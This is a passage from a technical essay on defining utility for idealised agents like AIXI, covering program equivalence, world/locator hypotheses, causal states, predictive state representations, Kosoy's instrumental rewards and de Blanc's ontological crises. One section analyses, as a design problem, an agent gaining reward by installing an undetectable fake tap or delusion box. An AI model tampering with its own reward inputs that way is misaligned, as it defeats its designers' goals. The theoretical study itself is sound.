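Another problem is that two programs can be equally simple. In a language where copying a bit and inverting it each take one symbol, and where writing 0.01 takes as much code as writing 0.99, the shortest programs for $r$ and $w$ have the same length. Choosing the alphabetically first program would make the agent's goal depend on the order of the alphabet. Giving them equal weight would make every guess worth 1/2, because any guess that is right about $r$ is wrong about $w$. Teutsch and Zimand (2014), in *On approximate decidability of minimal programs*, avoid ties by numbering all programs and calling a program minimal if no program with a smaller number computes the same function. This always selects one program, but the choice between equally short programs then depends on the numbering.

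No algorithm can make this selection in general, because none can decide which programs are equivalent. Given an environment program $p$ and any computation $T$, let $q$ be a program that runs $T$ in the background, one step at a time, and returns the same percepts as $p$ until $T$ halts, then returns a different one. Then $q$ is equivalent to $p$ exactly if $T$ never halts, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Running two programs side by side may reveal a difference, but if it hasn't, one could still appear later.

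An agent might settle for a short list of candidates for the simplest program. For finite strings, an algorithm can turn any string into a fairly short list that includes a description whose length is within a constant of the minimum. For functions, Teutsch and Zimand prove that this fails in some programming language that is as efficient as any other up to a constant number of bits. In that language, any algorithm that takes program number $e$ and returns a list certain to include its minimal equivalent must sometimes return a list whose size is proportional to $e$, which is hardly better than listing every program up to $e$.

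These results show that the shortest program is hard to find, but it is still well defined. AIXI already uses quantities that no algorithm can compute, so a theorist who accepts AIXI can also accept an uncomputable choice of representative. The remaining objection, which applies even to an ideal agent, is that the shortest program depends on the programming language.

### Lists without repetition

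In some languages, each behaviour has only one program, so there are no equivalence classes to divide. Friedberg's *Three Theorems on Recursive Enumeration* (1958) showed how to enumerate without duplication. The method yields a list, called a Friedberg numbering, in which every computable function appears exactly once, including functions that are undefined for some inputs. An algorithm can run any entry given only its number.

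This is consistent with the fact that no algorithm can recognize equivalent programs in an ordinary language, and a theorem in *Characteristics of Minimal Effective Programming Systems* (Moelius, 2012) explains why. Algorithms can translate a programming language into a Friedberg numbering and back exactly when some algorithm can decide which programs in the language are equivalent. This condition is necessary because an algorithm that translated programs into the list could be used to decide whether two programs were equivalent, by checking whether they had the same number. No algorithm can decide this for an ordinary language, so a designer with working code for the water tank would have no general method for finding its entry in the list.

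There is more than one such list. Pour-El (1964), in *Gödel numberings versus Friedberg numberings*, found two such that no algorithm can translate either into the other. *Game arguments in some existence theorems of Friedberg numberings* (2015) proves this again by analysing games, and also constructs an infinite sequence of such lists, no two of which are translatable in either direction. Schinzel (1982) showed that any ordinary programming language is a combination of infinitely many Friedberg numberings of this kind. Each of them keeps one program per function, and the subject itself does not determine which list to use.

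A program's position in a list is also a poor measure of its simplicity. Every program in a Friedberg numbering is minimal, since no equivalent program has a smaller number. Teutsch and Zimand prove that if translation into a language increases program numbers by no more than some computable bound, no algorithm can list infinitely many of that language's minimal programs. But an algorithm can list all the minimal programs of a Friedberg numbering just by counting. So no computable bound limits how far down the numbering a simple function may be, and neither does the constant $c$ of the invariance theorem.

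Repetition is useful in ordinary programming languages. *Optimal Enumerations and Optimal Gödel Numberings* (1974) showed that in the most efficient languages, functions with short programs also account for a high proportion of all programs. The padding in Hutter's argument reflects the same link between having a short program and having many programs, which is lost in a list without repetition.

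The internal states of a listed program are also awkward for a readout. Friedberg describes the construction through a clerk who carries out all the original enumerations at once, with only finitely many under way at each step. A machine that ran an entry this way would fill much of its memory with records of other enumerations. The tank might still be in those records, but the order of the clerk's work would determine which version of it the machine used.

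### A world and a locator

Under Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter objected that a program for the universe also has to include the observer's position, which could take a huge amount of data. Hutter makes this position a separate part of the hypothesis. A world program $q$ outputs a long string $u$ that describes the whole universe. A second program $s$, the locator, reads $u$ and extracts the observations $o$:

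$$U(q)=u,\qquad U(s,u)=o$$

Among the pairs that reproduce the observations so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total length $\ell(q)+\ell(s)$.

Counting the locator's length prevents us from choosing a short program that merely lists every possible string. For example, a very short program can write out the whole numbers in binary one after another, and the resulting string contains a description of our universe somewhere. But a locator for that description would have to contain the entire description, so the program and locator together are extremely long. In ordinary physics the locator is short. Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits for the Earth among the planets and 33 bits for one person among 7 billion, or 111 bits in total.

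The sum also makes it possible to compare theories that explain the same data differently. A heliocentric model needs a longer locator than a geocentric one, because the locator must convert the planets' positions into the view from Earth. If the two models predicted equally well, Hutter would prefer the heliocentric one exactly when its world program was shorter by more bits than the conversion added to its locator.

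The split is attractive for state-based utility because the readout can take $u$ as its input and ignore the scratch work on the machine's tapes. Two world programs that produce the same $u$ by different methods then describe the same world. The split also removes one difficulty in the code-swap proof, where machines that computed the same function still gave equivalent programs different weights. Once the world is an output, each world has the same weight on all such machines.

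The sealed bit is still undetermined, however. Two strings $u$ can differ in the bit inside the box while the locator never reads that position, and the lengths of the two world programs depend on the machine. The encoding of the world is also undetermined. In one of Hutter's examples, each position in $u$ stands for a point in space and time, with a 1 if a particle occupies it and a 0 if not. A second pair can have a world program that outputs $u$ with every bit inverted and a locator that inverts the bits back. The observations are the same, but a readout that counts 1s as water would now show the tank as full when it is empty. As with $r$ and $w$, the inversion adds a few bits in one language and may save a few in another.

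The boundary between the world and the locator can also move. Starting from any pair $(q,s)$, one can build others that give the same observations:

| World program | World it outputs | Locator |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | One universe | $s$ |
| Runs every program | All computable universes | Uses $q$ to find the right universe, then applies $s$ |
| Prints zeros | Nothing but zeros | Runs $q$ itself, then applies $s$ |
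| Runs $q$, then applies $s$ | The observations alone | Copies them out |

Hutter gives the pair with all computable universes and shows that it is only a constant number of bits longer than the original. The same is true of the other two, since each needs only a fixed set of instructions for combining $q$ and $s$. The four are interchangeable for prediction. But the colony is part of the world only in the first two rows, and in the second row colonies exist in some universes whether or not the agent launches its ship.

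The constants do not depend on $q$ or $s$, so observations cannot change the odds between the rows. If running all programs takes 50 extra bits, the odds against the multiverse are $2^{50}$ to 1 whatever the agent sees. A change of machine with $c=200$ can easily reverse a 50-bit gap. Hutter suggests that one might even treat a non-trivial $q$ in the best pair as evidence for an objective reality. But moving all of $q$ into the locator adds only a constant number of bits, so the machine may determine whether the best pair has a non-trivial $q$. Hutter leaves the details of the machine aside because the conclusions typically don't depend on them, which is reasonable for conclusions about prediction but not for a utility function that reads $u$.

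UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", applies similar reasoning to observers. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* treats conscious beings as patterns of information. A pattern's weight is the probability that a given universal Turing machine outputs it when running a random program. People should then reason as if their present moment of experience were drawn at random with these weights. If each program consists of a world and a locator, someone who is easier to locate has more weight. Shortening the locator by 20 bits makes a moment about a million times as likely.

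UDASSA assigns definite probabilities to different worlds that contain the same experience, but only after someone chooses the "given" machine in Finney's definition. The reference page *UDASSA* calls the method universal in the limited sense that its likelihood ratios, compared with any other way of sampling observers, have a bound that depends on how complicated the other way is. This bound still allows large changes in the weights of individuals. Hutter's index for one person among 7 billion takes only 33 bits, and a machine with a one-bit code for a particular person's index would make that person billions of times easier to locate than almost anyone else. If an agent's utility function gave more weight to people who are easier to locate, the choice of machine would help determine whose welfare counted most.

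## States defined by what the agent could observe

Every rule for picking one program from an equivalence class, by length or by position in a list, depends on a choice of machine or list. A designer can avoid that choice by requiring all programs in a class to have equal utility, so it doesn't matter which of them is the world. This requirement limits what the agent can value and leads to a notion of state that doesn't refer to how programs work internally.

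### Utility as a function of behaviour

Write $B_p$ for the behaviour of a program $p$. Suppose that $u(p,a_{1:m})=u(q,a_{1:m})$ for all action sequences whenever $p$ and $q$ are observationally equivalent. Then there is a function $F$ such that

$$u(p,a_{1:m})\;=\;F(B_p,a_{1:m})$$

For any behaviour $B$ that some program has, we can define $F(B,a_{1:m})$ as $u(p,a_{1:m})$, where $p$ is any program with that behaviour. The choice of $p$ doesn't matter, since all programs with behaviour $B$ are equivalent and have the same utility. Conversely, every function of behaviour and actions gives equivalent programs equal utility.

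In the formula for expected utility by equivalence class, the within-class weights now all multiply the same number. They add up to 1, so they disappear:

$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid h,\pi]\;=\;\sum_C P(C\mid h)\,F(C,a^{\pi C})$$

Exchanging the codes of two equivalent programs no longer affects any decision, because it leaves the total weight of their class unchanged.

A utility of this kind can still distinguish cases that a history-based utility can't, because behaviour includes what the agent would have received under other actions. In the one-step tank example, painting the gauge produces the history "paint, full" whether the pump works or is dead, and a history-based utility must give that history a single value. But the behaviours differ, because pumping would have returned "full" if the pump works and "empty" if it is dead. The designer can therefore assign utility 1 to worlds where pumping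 would have returned "full", even if the agent paints. However, pumping would also have returned "full" in the program with the stuck gauge, so this utility can't distinguish that program from the one with the working pump.

Averaging as in $\bar u$ would turn this into a history-based utility that assigns the history "paint, full" the value 5/7, which depends on the prior.

### A bet that the requirement allows

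Requiring equivalent programs to have equal utility doesn't remove every arbitrary weight. The program described earlier returns its bit $x$ if the first action is 0 and its bit $y$ if it is 1, then erases both. The four possible settings of $x$ and $y$ give four different behaviours, so utility may still depend on whether the bits were equal, even though the agent sees only one of them.

Suppose that on $U$ the versions 00 and 11 have 10-bit codes, and the versions 01 and 10 have 13-bit codes. The agent takes its first action, sees one bit, and bets on whether the other bit was the same. If it sees $x=1$, the versions 11 and 10 remain, and the odds are 8 to 1 that the bits are equal. No later percept changes these odds.

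Now suppose $V$ swaps the codes, giving the short ones to the versions with unequal bits. The universal mixture stays the same because, whichever action comes first, each pair contains one version that returns 0 and one that returns 1. But the odds are now 8 to 1 in favour of unequal bits, so the agent reverses its bet.

The example of two slot machines that either pay together or take turns has the same gap. Its two random programs are equivalent, but the deterministic programs that make them up are not. To close the gap, the requirement must cover mixtures of programs. Two mixtures that give all percepts the same probabilities under every sequence of actions must have the same expected utility.

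### Histories with the same future

A program's behaviour covers every step from the first. After a history $h$, the rest of its behaviour is a map from future actions to future percepts, and two histories that leave the same map can count as the same state.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode used this idea in the late 1950s for finite automata, machines that read a string and accept or reject it. Two strings belong to the same class if, whatever string is added to the end of both, the results are either both accepted or both rejected. When there are finitely many classes, the smallest automaton has one state for each, and any two smallest automata differ only in the names of their states. The classes depend only on which strings are accepted, so all automata that accept the same strings give the same classes.

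In an example with actions, a bell rings on every third press of a button. At each step the agent presses or waits, and it hears a ring or silence. One program counts the presses modulo 3. An equivalent program counts them modulo 6 and rings whenever the count reaches 3 or returns to 0. The table shows whether each experiment would succeed.

| Presses so far, modulo 3 | Press once: ring | Press twice: silence, ring | Press three times: silence, silence, ring |
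|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | Yes |
| 1 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |

The rows all differ, so there are at least three classes of histories. There are no more than three, because the count modulo 3 determines every later ring. The program that counts to 6 has six internal states, but its states 0 and 3 belong to the same row, as do 1 and 4, and 2 and 5. A utility function on the classes therefore can't reward a count of 0 without equally rewarding a count of 3. It can reward being one press away from a ring, and that reward is the same under both programs.

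Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, extends the method to probabilities. It groups two pasts together if they give every future the same probability, and calls the resulting classes causal states. *Computational Mechanics* (1999) shows that these states give the unique smallest representation consistent with accurate prediction. For this reason, *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) calls the machine built from them the "natural canonical" model of a process.

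A process that someone only watches doesn't show what would happen if they intervened. *Causal blankets* (2020) warns that when part of a system is hidden, its causal states support predictions but don't guarantee counterfactual claims. An agent needs a version with actions as inputs, which *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) provides. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, apply it to agents. In their canonical environment model, two histories $h$ and $h'$ are in the same state if

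$$\Pr(\text{future percepts}\mid\text{future actions},h)\;=\;\Pr(\text{future percepts}\mid\text{future actions},h')$$

for every sequence of future actions.

A state defined by what the agent could observe is a set of histories, so it can't include a sealed bit or anything else that doesn't affect percepts. An agent that remembers its history and knows the environment's behaviour always knows which state it is in.

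### Small programs with infinitely many states

Causal states are minimal only among models whose state is determined by the history. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) measures size by the information the states store, and by that measure no other optimal predictor of this kind is smaller. But a program with a hidden random state can be much smaller.

Baltieri and colleagues give an example with one hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit with a fair coin toss, action 1 leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading. Suppose a reading is wrong 10% of the time. Each reading of 1 since the last reset multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by nine, and each reading of 0 divides them by nine. If the 1s exceed the 0s by $k$, the odds are $9^k$ to 1. Every value of $k$ leads to a different prediction, so the environment has infinitely many causal states even though the program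 has only two states. A causal state specifies how likely the bit is to be 1, but not its actual value.

The number of states changes if we consider only the actions the agent actually takes. Baltieri and colleagues connect the same environment to a controller that resets the bit, leaves it alone for one or two steps, and resets it again. There are at most three readings between resets, so $k$ stays between −3 and 3 and the number of states is finite.

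A smaller model that covers only the agent's own policy is often enough for prediction, but it would be a bad basis for utility. If an agent in Hibbard's three-bit world always kept its switch on, the hidden bit would make no difference to any future percept under a model restricted to that policy. The agent could then remove the bit from its utility function by deciding never to observe it. The states used to define utility must therefore cover every action the agent could take.

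An infinite set of states may still have a short description. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2012) call an experiment like the ones in the bell table a test. They arrange the success probabilities of all possible tests in an infinite matrix, with one row for each history and one column for each test. They regard the matrix as "the system itself" and everything else as a model of it.

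If the matrix has finite rank $k$, some $k$ of its columns determine all the others by weighted sums. Singh and colleagues call the corresponding tests core tests and use their success probabilities as the state. The three tests for the bell are core tests, so they determine the probabilities of all other tests. For example, the probability that the next press is silent is the sum of the probabilities in the second and third columns. A different set of core tests would work as well and would describe the same matrix.

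Singh and colleagues also prove that a program with $k$ hidden states can't produce a matrix of rank greater than $k$. In the noisy example the rank is therefore at most 2, and two probabilities are enough to describe each of the infinitely many causal states.

### Rewards that no experiment can reveal

Defining states by their futures excludes some goals that are easy to write in terms of a program. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) considers agents that value things they don't perceive. For instance, someone in Dominica who donates money to prevent malaria in Africa usually never sees the result. A natural model makes the reward depend on a hidden state, but Kosoy's first example shows that the agent may then be unable to learn what to do.

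The world in this example starts in a state worth 1/2, and every later state is either good, worth 1, or bad, worth 0. The agent has two actions, plus and minus, and always receives the same percept. Under one hypothesis, plus always leads to the good state and minus to the bad one, and under the other, the reverse is true. The agent knows the value of each state and can't do irreversible damage. But the best action is different under each hypothesis, and the percepts give the agent no evidence for either one.

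Suppose the hypotheses are equally likely and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. An agent that knew the true environment from the start would get 9.5 in total, while every policy available to the actual agent gets 5 on average. This expected shortfall of 4.5 is the actual agent's Bayesian regret.

Replacing each reward by its expected value given the history, as $\bar u$ does, removes this loss from the calculation. The reward is then 1/2 at every step, so even an agent that knows the environment gets only 5, and the regret is zero. Kosoy therefore rejects the replacement for measuring learning, because it lowers the standard of comparison even though it preserves the expected utility of every policy.

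Kosoy attributes the failure to the good and bad states having different rewards but no observable difference. The donor would be in the same position if they cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence had no effect on the world. People in Africa, by contrast, can be counted and their health measured.

*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that a standard problem can easily fall into this class. In one such problem, an agent walks along a corridor of five cells, loading at one end and unloading at the other. It observes only whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, not whether it is carrying a load. The load doesn't affect any future observation, so the predictive state leaves it out, and the model's ten states merge into five, one for each cell.

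The best approximation to the reward gives 0.5 for being at either end, loaded or not, and an agent that maximizes it walks to one end and stays there. Its average true reward is 0.6, compared with 1.2 for random actions and 4.5 for the best policy. Baisero and Amato examined 63 problems, mostly from a standard collection, and found 8 in which predictive states can't represent the reward exactly.

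Their remedy adds expected rewards to the predictions, so two hidden states merge only if their predicted future rewards and percepts both match. This restores the best policy in the corridor. However, it takes the reward on hidden states as given, so it can't help when two equivalent programs lead to different rewards. In Kosoy's example, the two hypotheses would remain separate, and the method would provide no way to choose between them.

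The corridor problem has an easier solution, which is to make the reward a function of the history as well as the state. The reward can then depend on the load, because an agent that remembers reaching the loading end knows that it has a load, even though no later percept would show it.

### Instrumental states

Kosoy calls a state defined by its observable consequences an instrumental state, and builds it up one step at a time. A state for zero steps contains no information. A state for $n+1$ steps specifies the probability of each percept after each action, and the $n$-step state that follows each possible percept. The infinite version specifies the probabilities for all future steps, so it amounts to a complete stochastic environment starting now. Any two different instrumental states assign different probabilities to some result under some policy.

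Each hidden state of a program corresponds to one instrumental state, which is defined by the future percepts that hidden state would produce. The programs that count presses modulo 3 and modulo 6 therefore use the same three instrumental states. A reward function on instrumental states applies to every program, so the designer doesn't need to find the bell's counter in each program's memory.

Kosoy requires the reward function $R$ to be continuous and affine. Continuity means that two states must have nearly equal rewards if they agree on everything for long enough. Affine means that for any two states $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and any probability $p$,

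$$R(p\theta+(1-p)\theta')\;=\;pR(\theta)+(1-p)R(\theta')$$

The state on the left gives every percept the average of its probabilities under $\theta$ and $\theta'$. No experiment can distinguish it from a lottery that produces $\theta$ with probability $p$ and $\theta'$ otherwise. Under expected utility theory, the lottery's value is the average on the right. If the state on the left had any other value, the reward would again depend on something unobservable.

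This excludes even the bet on two bits. With one step, two actions and two percepts, an instrumental state consists of the chance of a 1 after action 0 and the chance of a 1 after action 1. These pairs fill a square, and the four versions of the two-bit program are its corners. The centre of the square is an equal mixture of 00 and 11, and also of 01 and 10. If the reward is 1 for equal bits and 0 for unequal bits, an affine function would have to give the centre the value 1 by the first mixture and 0 by the second, so no affine function matches these rewards.

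The same condition removes the dependence on how probability is divided among programs. After a history $h$, the agent's uncertainty about programs and their random choices is a lottery over instrumental states. Let $\xi_h$ be the environment whose probabilities are the mixture's predictions after $h$. If we set aside programs that stop returning percepts, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid h]\;=\;R(\xi_h)$$

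Two reference machines with the same universal mixture therefore lead the agent to the same choices. Machines with different mixtures may still lead it to different choices, as they do for AIXI.

### The hidden bit and the hidden bias

Hibbard's hidden bit is well defined at this level. Its two encodings, $r$ and $w=1-r$, led to opposite guesses, but in both programs the visible bit $v$ takes the value of $r$ one step later, because the original copies $r$ and the rewritten program inverts $w$. The designer can therefore ask the agent to guess the next value of $v$, the second observed variable, if the switch is off. The best guess is the last value of $s$ under either program. A designer could also ask for the opposite of $v$'s next value, which would be a different request but would still mean the same thing in both programs.

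For the coin and the urn, the designer can use the probability that the next percept is a 1 as the reward. This probability equals the bias in the coin program and the share of balls marked 1 in the urn program, so the expected reward after any history is the same in both. The designer can't reward a hidden bias above 1/2, because that reward isn't continuous. Biases of 0.5 and 0.500001 give almost the same predictions for a very long time, but the first would get a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1.

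### An experiment for every reward

The restriction to continuous, affine rewards has a second justification. Kosoy considers experiments that are certain to end after a finite time in every environment. The agent follows some policy, stops, and calculates a bounded score from what it has seen. The expected score is a function of the starting state. By Kosoy's Theorem 1, this function is always a continuous, affine reward function, and every continuous, affine reward function with values between 0 and 1 is the expected score of some such experiment.

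Part of the proof is visible on the square. Let $x$ and $y$ be the chances of a 1 after the two actions, and let the reward be $0.3x+0.6y$. The agent has only one first action, so it can't measure both chances. It can choose action 0 with probability 1/3 and action 1 with probability 2/3, and multiply the percept by 0.9. The expected score is

$$\tfrac13\cdot 0.9x+\tfrac23\cdot 0.9y\;=\;0.3x+0.6y$$

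In general, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to how much the reward can vary with that action's results. For rewards that depend on many steps, Kosoy repeats the construction after each percept. For rewards that depend on the infinite future, continuity allows an approximation from finitely many steps plus a series of ever smaller corrections. The agent randomly chooses whether to measure the approximation or one of the corrections. A single score can be anywhere between −2 and 2, which may be outside the reward's range, but the average over repetitions from the same state is exact.

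The agent doesn't have to perform the experiment, and performing it may destroy what the agent values. Kosoy imagines an agent called Clippy that wants paperclips inside a box. Levers control machinery that shapes scrap metal, and a window lets Clippy check the result, but opening the window's shutter makes the machinery ruin the metal. Clippy does best by opening the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do and otherwise keeping it closed, even though it then can't see the paperclips. Unlike the sealed box, this one has a window that could be opened at any time.

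Kosoy also allows rewards that depend on the history as well as the instrumental state, and calls them semi-instrumental. The load in the corridor requires such a reward. The drawback of this generality is that for any prior and any policy, however foolish, one can construct a semi-instrumental reward that makes the policy optimal.

### What the regret bound assumes

If an experiment can estimate the reward, an agent has some prospect of learning to obtain it. Kosoy proves that the regret goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient, under these conditions:

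- The agent sees the complete state at every step, though it may not know what the state is worth. A robot that sorts balls by weight can tell gold from silver without knowing which is heavier.
- The agent knows the reward function and a prior over possible laws of motion, and the prior generates the true law.
- An experiment exists for every state, and its expected duration $t_{\text{est}}$ is bounded.
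- The environment has no traps, meaning that no mistake does permanent damage. A finite number $\tau$ bounds how much a bad starting state can cost a patient agent.

Let $\gamma$ be the factor by which each step of delay multiplies a reward, and scale utility to lie between 0 and 1. For $\gamma$ close to 1, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t_{\text{est}})(D_1+1)(D_2+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

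where $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure the size of the set of reward functions that the possible laws produce. The agent alternates between acting on a hypothesis drawn from its current beliefs and running experiments to estimate the reward.

If the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows from a thousand steps to a million, the expression shrinks by a factor of about 8. The corresponding bound for visible rewards has a square root and shrinks by a factor of about 22. The universal mixture meets neither the condition on visible states nor the one on traps, so the theorem doesn't show that a universal agent with instrumental rewards would learn to do well.

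### What the agent can't value

An agent with an instrumental reward is indifferent to a bit in a sealed box, and it can't value a colony beyond its horizon. The agent can value the condition of the colonists' ship while the ship is in range, because it could inspect it. Once nothing from the ship can reach the agent, the reward is the same whether the colonists flourish or vanish.

A more practical problem is that the agent can still gain reward from a delusion box if the box is permanent. Suppose the tank has a tap, and the reward is the probability that water would flow if the agent opened it. The agent then gains nothing by painting the gauge. But if it can install a fake tap that it can never remove or detect, and that will pass every future test, the resulting instrumental state is the same as with a full tank, and so is the reward. A semi-instrumental reward could penalize the installation,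 but the designer would have to foresee every such trick, as with Heinisch's history-based utility. Hibbard's agent avoids this problem only because it can turn its switch off again.

The agent's own death raises a similar difficulty. In Kosoy's example, a robot bodyguard can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. One way to represent the robot's destruction is a special percept that arrives at every step after death and never before. All outcomes after death then have the same future percepts, so they form a single instrumental state with a single reward. The robot therefore can't prefer a death that saves the person to one that doesn't.

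Kosoy discusses several possible solutions. One is that the robot might expect to become a "ghost" that still receives percepts but can no longer act. A simplicity prior could support this expectation if the program that generates a camera's video is simpler when it doesn't stop at the robot's shutdown. The outcomes would then have different instrumental states. Kosoy considers this solution fragile and unlikely to guarantee reasonable behaviour. It also makes the robot's willingness to die depend on the details of the prior.

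Another option is to allow many dead states with the same percept and different rewards. This handles self-sacrifice easily but gives up any guarantee of learning. It also brings back the original problem, because a program in which the person survives can predict the same observations as one in which the person dies, and the robot can choose between them only by its prior. The robot could favor the program in which ordinary physics continues after its death, but it would do so because that program is simpler, as with the colony ship.

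Kosoy prefers to pursue delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can hand decisions to an external adviser and so avoid the traps the adviser knows about. Rewards for dead states could be arbitrary, but rewards for living states would have to be instrumental, and the agent would need a safe way to estimate them. Kosoy thought a regret bound plausible under these assumptions but left the proof for later work. In such a system, the agent's choices take account of what happens after its death through the adviser's beliefs.

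Kosoy suggests that human self-sacrifice may work in a similar way, with society as the adviser. This would explain one person dying for others, but not all of humanity sacrificing itself, since no adviser would remain outside humanity. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, instead uses hypotheses about both physical states and computations. A construction called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe runs. A utility function on those computations wouldn't have to refer to anything the agent could observe.

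### The charge of verificationism

The restriction resembles verificationism, a doctrine associated with the Vienna Circle of the 1920s and 1930s, which holds that a statement about the world has meaning only if observations could support or refute it. Some descriptions of predictive states come close to this view. According to *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), someone who knows the expected outcomes of all possible tests knows everything about a system's state. A critic can object that the colonists are either alive or dead, whether or not anyone on Earth could check.

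A defender can reply that Kosoy's condition restricts only what the agent values, not what it believes, so the agent may be almost certain that the colony exists. This answers the objection about meaning, but the agent would still do nothing for the colonists.

The condition is also less restrictive than the word "verificationism" suggests. The reward depends on what an experiment would show, even if nobody carries it out, so the paperclips Clippy never sees still count, as do the people the donor in Dominica never meets.

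The best argument for the restriction is that without it an agent may have no way to learn its goal, as in the example with the plus and minus actions. This gives a designer a reason to prefer learnable goals, but it doesn't show that unlearnable goals are mistaken. Someone who launches the ship for the colonists' sake can accept never being able to confirm that it helped them.

The restriction also depends on the agent's equipment. If an agent permanently loses its only camera, its later rewards can no longer depend on things that only the camera could show, even though those things haven't changed. Instrumental states are canonical for given lists of actions and percepts, but two agents in the same room may have different lists.

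### Extending a reward from one model to all

Even with the lists fixed, a designer has to write a reward function for every possible environment. Most designers would start from a single model, such as the bell that rings on every third press, and assign 1 to the state just before a ring and 0 to the other two. These values don't determine the rest. Consider two ways to extend them:

| Reward | Three states of the working bell | Bell that never rings |
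|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next press rings | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| One minus the chance that the first ring comes on the second or third press | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

Both rewards are continuous and affine, and both have experiments of at most three steps. They agree on every state of the designer's model and on all mixtures of those states. If the bell is broken, one reward is always 0 and the other is always 1.

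Kosoy considers choosing the extension that varies least across states, but the natural ways of measuring variation usually leave ties. Another suggestion is to choose the extension whose experiment and scoring rule have the shortest program. That program's length depends on which universal Turing machine is used as the reference, so the utility function would depend on that choice too.

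## Structure shared by different models

The two bell rewards agree when the bell works and disagree when it is broken, so a designer needs a rule for translating a goal from one model to another. One approach is to look for structure that every good model of the same world must contain. If utility depended only on that structure, the agent's choice of program would no longer affect it.

### Translating a utility function

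When an agent replaces its model of the world, a utility function written for the old model may stop making sense. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, a designer might ask an agent that knows classical physics to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the motion of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what the request means.

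De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. In each model, a table $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state after action $x$, and a table $A$ gives the probabilities of the percepts in each state. Suppose the designer defined utility on the states of an old model $O_0$, and the agent now believes a new model $O_1$. The method looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by their probabilities in that distribution.

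The map should depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels their states. To find it, de Blanc adds a second map $\psi$ from old states to new ones and measures how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model, applies the action there, and translates the result back. The best pair of maps minimizes

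$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over states. It is zero if the substitute predictions are exactly right and grows as they get worse. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each percept term, which makes the sizes of the tables incompatible. The version here follows the paper's verbal description.)

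De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then learns that there are five. The agent can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. A computer search found the map in the first two columns below. The last two columns show the translated utility for de Blanc's goal of standing at the right end and for a different goal of standing in the second cell.

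| New cell | Old cell | Goal: right end | Goal: second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The change leaves the first goal intact. The second goal becomes partly a matter of degree, because the new middle cell does not correspond to any single cell in the old corridor.

The method also handles Hibbard's hidden bit $r$ and its negation $w$. The best map pairs each state of one program with the state of the other that has the same $s$ and $v$ but the opposite hidden bit. It gets a perfect score of zero, and no other map does as well because the hidden bit affects the next value of $v$. If the designer wants the agent to guess $r$, the translated utility rewards guessing $1-w$ in the other program. The same guess is then right in both programs, so their relative weight no longer matters.

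De Blanc suggests that a designer could write a utility function for one model and translate it to all the others before switching the agent on. For programs with finitely many states, this would supply the readout that Mennen left open.

### When several maps fit equally well

The translation is no longer unique when a model has a symmetry. For example, suppose a model of the sealed bit has two states, 0 and 1, no action changes the state, and the percept is always the same. If the new model is a copy of this one, one map sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and another swaps them. Both maps have a perfect score, but switching from one to the other reverses which bet on the bit is correct. De Blanc's requirement that labels be irrelevant means the names "0" and "1" can't be used to choose between the maps, and nothing else distinguishes the two states.

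Requiring the map to match the programs' starting states would break the tie. A program whose box starts with a 1 would then correspond to one whose box starts with a 0, and betting on 0 would count as correct in both. This makes the within-class weights irrelevant, but the translated utility no longer tracks the bit.

If the new model leaves out the box, its single state must map to some distribution over the old states, with probability $q$ on 0. For each action, the score includes the penalty $-\log_2 q-\log_2(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q=1/2$. Each bet is therefore worth 1/2 on every reference machine. This seems reasonable given that the new model has no box, but it leaves the agent with no reason to prefer one bet to the other.

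Ambiguity can come from the search as well as from ties. The search started with random maps and improved them by small changes, and it found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. The corridor table shows the best of ten runs. An agent that stopped at another local optimum might adopt a different utility function.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models and doesn't cover an agent whose sensors change. Kosoy sees no reason to expect the translated utility to be an instrumental reward, so two mixtures of programs that make the same predictions could still have different utilities.

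### Natural latents

De Blanc's method searches for a translation after the second model exists. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what a designer could put in the first model to guarantee that a translation will exist. A latent is an unobserved variable, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to some observations but may explain them with different latents. The observations come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a natural latent $\Lambda$ must meet two conditions:

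- **Mediation:** once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything that connects them.
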